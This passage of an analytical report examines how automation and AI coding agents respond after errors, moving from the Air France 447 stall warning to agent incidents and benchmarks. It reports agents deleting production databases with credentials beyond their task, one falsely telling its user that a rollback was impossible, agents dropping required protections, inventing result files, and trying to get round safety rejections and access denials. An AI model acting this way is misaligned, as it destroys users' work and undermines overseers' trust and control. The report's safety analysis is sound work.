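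But the way the automation handed over made the pilots' task harder. The flight computers had a check designed to detect several blocked probes, and it had worked, but the crew got no message that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert then sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

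The automatic thrust control also left engine power too low for level flight. It had reduced power slightly because the crew had chosen a lower speed for the turbulence ahead. When it disconnected, the engines' fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed, but level flight needed about 95%. The pilots had to notice and correct this while dealing with the other problems.

The *flight director* is an automatic aid that displays crossbars to show a pilot how to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed but came back by themselves several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they were directing the pilot to climb, and the BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them. The autopilot stayed off until a pilot switched it on again. If the flight director had also stayed off until a pilot switched it on, these misleading instructions would not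 have appeared.

### What the crew did, and what they could have done

None of this put the aircraft into a stall. The control surfaces followed the pilots' commands throughout, and the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed, and reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody in the cockpit said that the aircraft was stalling.

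A much smaller response would probably have been enough at first. Even in the backup mode, the computers kept the aircraft nearly level unless a pilot moved the stick forward or back, so the pilot mainly needed to keep the wings level and restore the missing thrust. The false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right. Holding a steady nose angle and a suitable thrust for that minute was the closest the aircraft could come to stopping.

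The BEA did not think the behaviour was peculiar to this crew. It found that in earlier losses of airspeed in cruise, no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed had also produced no failure messages, although the real failure produced many.

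The safety assessment classed a complete loss of airspeed as "major" and, as with MCAS, assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly and respond correctly. The safety of a handover depends on that assumption, and earlier flights had already given reason to doubt it for the A330.

### The stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The A330's stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which small vanes on the fuselage measure. The vanes need enough airflow to give a reliable reading, so the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning if all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots. The designers chose this rule largely to prevent false warnings.

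On Flight 447 the stall became so deep that the measured speeds fell below the limit while the aircraft was still high above the ocean. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle decreased, the measured speeds rose, and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by mistakenly raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

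This reversal probably did not cause the crash. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds without a proper response, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. In its view, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might still have regained control. The silence therefore removed at most that small chance, along with a clue that could have helped the captain understand what was happening.

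A better rule would take account of what happened just before the reading became invalid. If an airliner's stall warning has been sounding at 35,000 feet, a further drop in measured speed does not mean the stall has ended. The warning could continue until a valid reading showed that the angle of attack had come down. On the pilots' forum PPRuNe, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed the BEA's recommendation that European regulators review how the warning works at very low measured speeds. One post quoted a European certification rule that requires a stall warning, once begun, to continue until the angle falls back to about where the warning started. The poster took this to prohibit any cut-off based on speed, though this is one contributor's interpretation, not a regulator's ruling.

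A warning that continues has a drawback too. If the angle-of-attack sensor is faulty, the warning may never stop, as happened on the Lion Air night flight to Jakarta, though that crew could still fly the aircraft. Uber's braking rule and the A330's warning rule both guarded against false alarms by withholding a response in extreme conditions, which turned out to be when people most needed one.

### When holding still costs little

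The harm from waiting depends on how fast the physical situation is getting worse and how long it will be before somebody can act. Waiting for a remote operator would have done almost no harm while the Cruise car was stationary, but the Uber car was moving towards the pedestrian at about 19 metres a second, so a one-second check used up most of the distance it had left.

Stopping or holding still does little harm when the system is already at rest or in a steady state it can maintain, it is not pressing on anybody, nothing dangerous is approaching it, and a person can understand the problem and act before any of this changes. A robot arm halted in open space meets these conditions. The same arm with a worker pinned behind it does not, even though its motors and brakes are in the same state. A controller that checks only whether the arm has stopped cannot distinguish the two situations.

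An aircraft in cruise can meet the conditions for a while if its nose angle and thrust are right for level flight. Flight 447's thrust was too low, so the automation handed over an aircraft whose state would slowly have got worse even if the pilots had done nothing. Designers can make a handover less harmful by having the automation put the system into a state that will last before handing over, and tell the person taking over which measurement has failed. If the state cannot last until that person is ready, the automation needs to take a further action itself. The section on deciding whether to act covers when this is better than waiting.

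## AI agents that devise their own recovery

In the preceding cases, engineers wrote every automatic response in advance. Uber's programmers chose the one-second wait and Airbus's designers chose the rule that silenced the stall warning, so investigators could later read each rule and find the assumption that had failed. An AI agent that encounters an error often has no such rule, so it devises a response on the spot, which may be one that nobody had considered. In April 2026, a coding agent responded to a mismatched credential by deleting a company's live database.

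### How an error becomes the next action

An agent works in a loop. The language model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command or a database query. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to a transcript, which the model reads before writing its next request. If the tool fails, the loop continues in the same way. The failure reaches the model only as text in the transcript, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery*.

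The right response depends on what that text says. Woo and colleagues give three examples:

- A data service is temporarily unavailable. The same request may work a moment later.
- An edit fails because the agent left a required field empty. The agent has to change the request.
- A service refuses access because the agent lacks permission. No retry will help, so the agent should stop and tell the user.

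Other messages, such as a report that a file is missing, are not enough to determine the right response. The agent may need to use a different path, run a different command, or ask what to do.

If a programmer had scripted these responses, the script could do only what the programmer wrote for each error, but an agent can try anything that its tools and permissions allow. Suppose a company gives a deployment script a password that also allows it to delete databases. The script will never delete one unless somebody writes that step into it. An agent with the same password might try deleting a database whenever it is stuck. Permissions that were harmless for years when only scripts used them can therefore become dangerous without anyone changing them.

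The same freedom lets an agent get past errors that no designer listed.

### PocketOS: a credential mismatch and a deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a widely used coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's *staging environment*, a test copy of its system. The founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

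The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. This required an *API token*, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see in its account.

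The published accounts do not include the cause of the mismatch, so the case cannot be clearly classified as *own error* or *another's harm*. But the mismatch itself had damaged nothing, and the obvious alternative was to stop and ask, which would have delayed a routine job in a test environment. Compared with that delay, the whole loss was secondary harm.

### The agent, the token and the provider

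Any one of several changes would have prevented most of the damage:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the mismatch and waits. | Nobody deletes anything. |
| The token can manage web domains but not delete storage. | Railway refuses the request. |
| Railway delays deletions that programs request, as it already did for those made in its dashboard. | PocketOS cancels the deletion the same afternoon. |
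| PocketOS keeps a recent backup with another company. | PocketOS restores the database itself and loses little. |

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions included a rule against destructive commands. The rule the agent later quoted covers commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so it did not literally cover storage volumes, although its purpose was clear enough. Crane argues more broadly that such rules are advisory, because the model receives them as text and nothing stops it from writing a request that breaks them.

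Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest access possible. He conceded that the process for creating a token had not made it obvious which kind to pick. But the narrower tokens mainly limit where a program can act, and Crane wanted to limit which actions it could take. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, even a token restricted to that environment could probably have deleted the live volume.

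Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, while a person who clicked "delete" in the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to do exactly what they requested. In an earlier case, described in the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

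Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, while Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that many readers blamed PocketOS. Both criticisms have some merit, since a tired employee could have sent the same request by mistake and PocketOS's latest independent backup was three months old. But the token had done no harm in that file until an agent went looking for one, so the agent's choice also mattered. For prevention, the token and the deletion delay are better places to start, because safeguards there protect the data whatever the model writes.

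### How the data came back

Accounts of the recovery seem to conflict, mainly because they date from different times. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. By then, PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data. Computing says this took two days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, confirming the recovery. Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full", so earlier reports of a permanent loss are out of date.

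The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. Both are probably right in substance, since Crane lost every recent backup he could have restored himself, but Railway still had a copy only its staff could reach.

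PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a volume. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database's contents, but not the volume that stored them, asked for the same rescue. A reply called the two situations very different because Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion. If the agent had instead erased the data from within the PocketOS database, Railway might not have been able to restore it.

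So the lasting loss of data was apparently small or nil. The harm lay in the interruption. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct them by hand. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request. (Other ways for agents and their users to roll back an action belong to the section on deciding whether to act.)

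### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Many reports used this text as the explanation of the incident, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

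Parts of the text are easy to check, because the agent's instructions and commands are in its transcript and Railway confirmed the request. The claim about a guess is harder to check. The model wrote it afterwards in answer to its user's question, when evidence of the disaster was already in the transcript. It could have produced a fluent admission whether or not the reason it gave had anything to do with the earlier choice. Reasoning written before the agent sent the request would be better evidence, though still not conclusive, but Crane's post contains none.

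The remedy depends on why the agent deleted the volume. Clearer labels might have prevented the deletion if the agent had mistaken a production volume for a staging one, but they would have helped much less if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to.

### Replit: a false statement about rollback

In July 2025, an AI agent made a false claim about its own error that its user could test. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives.

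In the parts of the conversation that Lemkin published on X, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This statement is the main evidence that the deletion was a response to an apparent error, so it is uncertain whether the deletion was a recovery action. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked.

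That false statement could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have abandoned recoverable data or overwritten it while rebuilding. Unlike the Air France crew, who were given no diagnosis at handover, Lemkin was confidently given a wrong one. People who take over from an agent therefore need to check the platform itself to see what they can still restore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

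### A cleanup script that deleted live files

A later case began with a clearer error, but all the evidence for it comes from one Reddit post, since deleted. TechRadar covered the post in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and *'I broke something'*.

A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. One job required refreshing a test folder, which the existing script could not do in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The folder contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location, here the developer's live files. The new script had some protection against deleting linked folders, but it did not cover the folders nested beneath them. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were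 live files, and the developer had no remote copy.

Human programmers also make this mistake with junctions. But a team that reuses a cleanup script has usually seen it work before, while the agent wrote its script during the job and ran it on a folder connected to live data. Abdelwahab claims that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse. He gives no figures, and according to the developer, this agent promptly told them to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

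### What happens to a task after an agent recovers

ReInBench, a collection of agent runs built by Duan and colleagues, gives a better idea of what is typical. Its data come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all released in 2025, and Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026. Two language models drafted the labels for each error, and three researchers checked every label.

The agents resolved 725 of their 1,403 errors. They resolved 54.8% on desktop and office tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. GPT-5 produced all of the web runs and none of the others, and its runs had no screenshots, so the gap is weak evidence of how the models compare.

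Resolving an error is not the same as finishing the job. In the 727 runs that contained at least one error, Duan and colleagues compared how many errors the agent resolved with whether it completed the task:

| Errors resolved in the run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

The figures would look much like this, with partial recovery seeming to be worth nothing, even if every recovery helped a little. A run can only fall into the middle group if it contains at least two errors, while the other groups include runs with a single error. Runs with more errors probably involve harder tasks.

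The 60% figure also overstates what recovery achieves by itself. Duan and colleagues count an error as unresolved if it persists to the end of the run, and a run that ends with an open error will often have failed because of that error. Nobody randomly assigned some agents to recover and others not to, so the table shows only an association. Resolving every error was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The task failed in 40% of the runs where agents resolved every labelled error and succeeded in a fifth of the runs where they resolved none.

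After resolving one error, an agent resolved a later error 76.0% of the time if it was of the same type and 47.5% of the time if it was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and a type the agent has already fixed is more likely to be an easy one, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

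If people could predict which errors an agent would resolve, they would need to step in only for the rest. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor on the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents would fail to resolve, depending on the model. They did not test whether stepping in at those points helped. The predictor also estimates only whether the agent will get past its error, and an agent can do damage in the process. For example, the PocketOS agent might well have cleared its credential mismatch by deleting the volume.

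### When the tool that fails is a safeguard

Some tools are safeguards. An agent may have to scan a report for confidential information before uploading it, or copy a file before editing it. If the scanner fails, the agent can still upload the report, and the job will seem finished to a user who looks only at the result.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, used fault injection to find out how often this happens. They gave seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task had a required protection. The agents ran with no injected faults, with random faults, or with faults aimed at the tool that provided the protection. The researchers checked whether the protection had been in place by examining the files, uploads and queries rather than relying on the agents' reports.

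The agent dropped the protection after the failure and carried on in 41 of 249 runs with the targeted fault, and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. It still completed its task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that scored only completion would have passed them.

The comparison of 41 with 9 needs some care, because agents in the two groups did not run into faults equally often. Agents also worked without the protection in many runs where nothing had failed. Combining the published counts and percentages gives this breakdown:

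| Condition | Runs | Unprotected in total | Dropped protection after a fault | Unprotected for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 84 | – | 84 |
| Random fault | 247 | 92 | 9 | 83 |
| Protecting tool fails | 249 | 123 | 41 | 82 |

The last column barely changes. About a third of the runs were unprotected for reasons unrelated to recovery, and failures of the protecting tool left another sixth unprotected. Bad recovery was therefore the smaller of the two problems in these tests, and fixing it would not have protected the other third.

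DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with the targeted fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it so often started without one, in 25 of 36 runs. The targeted fault raised Qwen Plus's share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points.

A second experiment, with four of the models, varied how many times the protecting tool failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs after one failure, 16 after two and 20 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping it in 13, 10 and 11 runs. Clearer error messages made little difference, as agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs when the tool reported an explicit failure and in 34% when it reported an unknown outcome. A lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because in 68 runs the agent checked a signed record, learned that the protection was missing, and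 still went ahead with the unprotected operation.

### Enforcing the protection outside the model

Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It attaches each requirement to the effect that needs protecting, such as an upload, and not to a particular sequence of tools. An agent whose scanner has failed may use a different scanner, but it may not upload the file unscanned. ARGUS works in three parts:

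1. It keeps a list of requirements and of the evidence that each has been met. The evidence applies to a specific version of a file, so editing a scanned file makes the scan invalid.
2. It can try out an agent's alternative plan on copies. A plan to copy a file and then edit it passes. A plan to edit the file and then copy it fails, because the original contents would be gone.
3. It checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, since a file or a permission may have changed in the meantime.

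In a test of 864 runs, there were 97 losses of protection, none of them in the 576 runs scheduled with ARGUS. Ma and colleagues say that a correctly working gate should produce this result, so it mainly confirms that they built the gate properly. The effect of ARGUS on task completion is more informative. When the protecting tool failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. It completed 21 of 33 when ARGUS also sent the agent the missing requirement and instructions for meeting it. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve.

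Permissions can also lapse between planning and acting. In scripted tests without a language model, the basic version of ARGUS allowed all 112 actions that relied on outdated authority, such as a revoked permission. A version that checked current permissions immediately before acting blocked all 112.

ARGUS's protection covers only the tools that pass through its gate. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file to send a request directly to Railway. A gate around the agent's approved tools would not have intercepted that request unless it also controlled the agent's command line or network access. ARGUS also limits the agent's improvisation with requirements that someone must write beforehand, so, like any script, it covers only the actions that person listed.

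### The same error delivered in different ways

An agent's response to an error message can depend on where the message appears in the transcript, even when the wording stays the same. Woo and colleagues tested this by showing failed tool calls to 13 openly available models and recording each model's next action. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading companies.

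Agents normally receive an error as the output of the tool that failed. When temporary faults were reported this way, five of the first six models retried in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never retried. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, retried in 98%. When the researchers moved the error into the user's message and removed the failed call, the five models responded correctly almost every time to temporary faults and to errors they could correct.

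But that change stopped Llama-3.1-8B from giving up when it should. It kept calling tools after being denied access, and an explicit instruction not to call any tool again had no effect in any of 60 attempts. The larger Llama-3.3-70B also kept going. It stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, but in 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added guidance to the user's message. When they left the failed call in place and put the same guidance in a new message after it, the model stopped in 100% of cases. For the other models, these last two methods gave almost the same results on average.

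The guidance told the model what to do next, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error. Even with the better form, two models tested on recorded coding sessions chose correctly in only 56% and 58% of cases, though that was 34 percentage points more than with the ordinary error message.

Woo and colleagues also built software that recognises errors and adds the guidance automatically. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark, it raised the pass rate after visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark. The gain was modest partly because the software gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors. It gave the wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest.

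In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. Without the added guidance, the agent still wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, and since it had no data, it must have made up the contents. With the guidance, it wrote no such file and reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Twelve runs on six tasks are too few to give a precise rate, but they do show a form of secondary harm that is easy to miss. A user may act on an invented result, which wouldn't happen if the agent had returned an error message.

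Better delivery of guidance to the model can also encourage a harmful recovery. The guidance for temporary faults says that a retry should succeed. But if a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry could charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues did not measure such side effects, but they recommend withholding the retry advice unless a repeated call is known to be safe.

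### From test runs to real harm

None of these experiments measures how much harm agents do in real use, or how often. Ma and colleagues used test files and a local database, so an unprotected upload harmed nobody. Duan and colleagues recorded whether the agent got past its error, but not any resulting harm to the user.

A rough calculation shows which figures are missing. Suppose an agent uploads files for a company, the scanner fails on one upload in 1,000, and the agent then uploads the file unscanned in a sixth of those cases, about the rate that Ma and colleagues found. One upload in 6,000 would then be unscanned. If one file in 100 is confidential, the company leaks a confidential file about once in 600,000 uploads. But the scanner's failure rate and the share of confidential files are invented, and if both were ten times higher or ten times lower, the result would change by a factor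 of 100. The one-sixth figure is also uncertain, because it averages over models that ranged from no losses to frequent ones and may include runs in which the agent never called the scanner.

Incidents such as PocketOS show how large the harm can be, but nobody has published how many times agents met a similar error and stopped, asked or fixed it harmlessly. People also post about deleted databases more readily than about errors that caused no damage. Model developers' own tests of destructive actions, which the next section covers, provide some of the missing information. To measure how often deployed agents cause such harm, companies would need to record the errors their agents meet and what the agents do next, including when nothing goes wrong.

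## How much attention behaviour after an error receives today

The PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive commands, but such a rule does not cover what an agent should do when a credential fails. The *neglect claim* is the broader complaint that designers and evaluators of AI agents work on preventing errors and completing tasks, but specify or test too little of what an agent may do after something goes wrong.

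The claim could be right about only some kinds of work. Engineers might have good recovery techniques that nobody tests in agents, or they might run thorough tests without having to show that the results are good enough. The claim therefore needs to be checked separately for techniques, evaluation and *assurance* (the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe).

### What agent benchmarks score

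A typical agent benchmark sets a fresh task and checks whether the agent completes it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) compare 12 existing benchmarks with their own. Three of the 12 (τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld) are task benchmarks that start every run from a clean state. AppWorld also checks for unwanted changes to data, but none of the three scores whether an agent corrected a particular error or told the user about it.

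The other nine benchmarks are about recovery, and seven of them date from 2026, so researchers are no longer ignoring the subject. But most of the nine insert the error, for example by making a function unavailable. An agent can easily notice a failed call, whereas its own mistakes often look like successes. For example, if it switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the phone company's system still reports that the change went through.

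Only one of the nine benchmarks, UndoBench, fully scores side effects, and two more do so in part. The other six could count a recovery as successful even if the agent damaged something else in the process. Dokme and colleagues chose the comparison criteria to show what their own benchmark adds, so the tally may be slightly unfair to the others.

Some measures may reward the wrong behaviour. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, defines "recovery quality" as the share of calls after an error in which the agent changed the failing call's arguments or switched to another tool, rather than repeating the call or giving up. An agent raises this score by finding another credential and trying a different tool, so the PocketOS agent's deletion request would probably have counted as good recovery. Stopping to ask lowers the score.

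### Tests that start from an agent's own mistake

To build SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues had ten openly available models attempt 487 tasks, then selected 129 errors from those runs. For each error, they restored the system to its state just after the mistake and had other agents continue from there. Some agents got no help, while others got a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it. A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In tests with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

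The strongest of the 12 models was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol:

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models corrected the error | All models recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Many of the errors may have had no fix, which would partly explain these low rates. GPT-6.1-sol faced 75 errors, and the researchers had demonstrated a fix for only 37 of them. On those 37, the best model completed 54% of recoveries when it had a plan. Most of the other models were much smaller than the ones leading companies sell, so the averages are weak evidence about the best current agents.

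The most direct support for the neglect claim comes from cases where a task score would have hidden the problem. In AppWorld, agents completed the task in 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them, in some cases a duplicate payment. In the τ²-bench customer service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, and no other model did so in more than 6%. Two of the smaller models never corrected the error but kept changing the affected record in about a quarter of their customer service runs. Those changes could be secondary harm, though Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each one was a mistake.

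The study also gives a reason to put prevention first. The researchers examined 30 recorded runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible. No recovery behaviour could have helped in those cases, so a developer who works mainly on preventing such actions is not necessarily neglecting recovery. But 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended, and the agent's later behaviour could have determined whether they were repaired.

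Researchers have also begun to work on theory. Johnson and colleagues knew of no good way to measure how well a system selects its response to a fault. In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) propose measuring *expected recovery regret*, how far an agent's way of recovering falls short of the best possible one when tools fail unpredictably. They report that a simple formula predicted this shortfall to within 0.05 on a normalised scale. Whether such a measure captures harm depends on how the best recovery is defined. If it is defined as the one that finishes the task in the fewest steps, the measure will leave out any damage done on the way.

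### OpenAI's tests of destructive actions

OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on safety testing, with each major model. An early one, the *Codex system card*, has a section headed "Codex makes a mistake". The main safeguard it describes is limiting what a mistake can affect. The coding agent ran in isolation, with no network access while the model was in control. The card lists harms that could otherwise occur, including accidental destruction of data in a remote database.

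By early 2026, OpenAI was also training models to avoid such mistakes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during the job. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that a safe agent should "recover from mistakes", and it reports a test of undoing work. After a long job, the agent has to reverse its own changes and leave the user's alone. The card gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

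| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reversed its own work perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse at undoing its own work, which it almost never did perfectly. A good score for avoiding destructive actions is therefore poor evidence that an agent can undo what it has done.

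The last row comes closest to measuring secondary harm, because an agent that destroys the user's work while reversing its own does more harm than if it had left everything alone. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work 43% of the time. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), has a section on destructive actions that reports how often models avoided overwriting a user's changes but gives no reversal score. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the new score as slightly lower, but overwriting rose from 12% to 17% of runs, an increase of about two-fifths. Each model completed the task without overwriting anything in only 44% of runs.

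The same card describes two improvised recoveries from OpenAI's own use of the model. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, it turned to three others without asking, stopped running programs and removed working copies of code. Some unsaved work on one of those machines may have been lost. In the other, a job could not read its files, so the model searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine to restart the job. This resembles what the PocketOS agent did. OpenAI found both cases with a monitor for all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so it does watch for harmful recoveries, although it doesn't publish a separate rate for them.

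Accidents still happened after release, even though the risk had been published. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases when it ran without isolation. These deletions seem to have been initial failures, caused by a mistake with a folder name, so they are better evidence for isolating agents than for testing recovery.

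### Tests that start at a barrier

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the clearest published tests of what a leading company's agent does immediately after something goes wrong. Two of them begin just after the agent has met a barrier:

- In one test, a second model has just rejected the agent's command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs, nearly always by trying a similar command again. GPT-6 Astra never did.
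- In the other, the agent has just met a warning or an "access denied" error in an office system. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. The 64% and 19% are not rates of harm, because the tests mostly involve low stakes and OpenAI switched off the other safeguards that would normally stop some of this behaviour.

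A test's starting point can greatly affect what it finds. In a separate set of workplace tests that began with ordinary tasks, OpenAI recorded GPT-5.6 Sol circumventing restrictions in only 0.4% of runs. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differed. But an agent that starts with a normal task may seldom meet a barrier, and a test that rarely produces errors shows little about how the agent responds to them.

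Another test removes the search tool from a task that needs it and checks whether the agent reports the missing tool in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report it ten times as often as Astra. This measures how honestly an agent hands over a task, which matters when a person has to decide what to do next.

These results rule out the strongest version of the neglect claim, that no leading developer tests behaviour after errors. But they come from one company, which designed and scored the tests itself, and they don't show how Anthropic or Google tests its agents.

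OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards also report results on destructive actions under general model safety, outside the main part of the company's safety framework. The capability assessments under its Preparedness Framework cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A framework organised around dangerous capabilities may give little weight to an agent that causes ordinary damage while trying to fix a mistake.

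### Where recovery has had attention for decades

Engineers already pay attention to recovery in general. Databases have long kept logs that let them undo a half-finished transaction after a crash, and aviation regulators require manufacturers to analyse what happens when equipment fails. Boeing did this analysis for MCAS, but it rested on a bad assumption about pilots.

Agent developers also have ready-made tools for handling errors. Woo and colleagues list several, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model, and a Claude Code feature that lets developers add context after a failure. These tools help an agent notice an error and try again, but the developer still has to decide which errors should make the agent stop.

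UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, includes recovery in the safety argument. UL says it addresses changes that autonomy makes necessary, such as dealing with faults without a human operator. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, the standard covers fault detection, fault mitigation and incident response.

Under UL 4600, a developer writes a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL Standards & Engagement says that for autonomous trucks this means answering questions such as what happens if mud covers a sensor. The developer explains how the vehicle's systems respond, including its fallback behaviour, and gives the timing the response assumes and the tests or field data that support it. A safety case like this for the Cruise pullover would have had to state how long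 remote staff took to connect, which would have shown that the car could start moving before anyone had looked at the scene.

But the standard sets no performance targets, pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so a developer could in principle answer every question about fallback behaviour and still choose a poor response. A rule such as the one in ISO 10218, which requires a way to move a robot arm without motor power, leaves less room for a poor choice.

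In March 2025, 17 months after the Cruise crash, an industry group published more specific guidance, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Immediate Post-Crash Behaviors* (2025). It covers what a driverless vehicle should do immediately after a crash and how to evaluate that behaviour. The timing suggests that earlier guidance had left a gap, even though recovery was already an established subject in the field.

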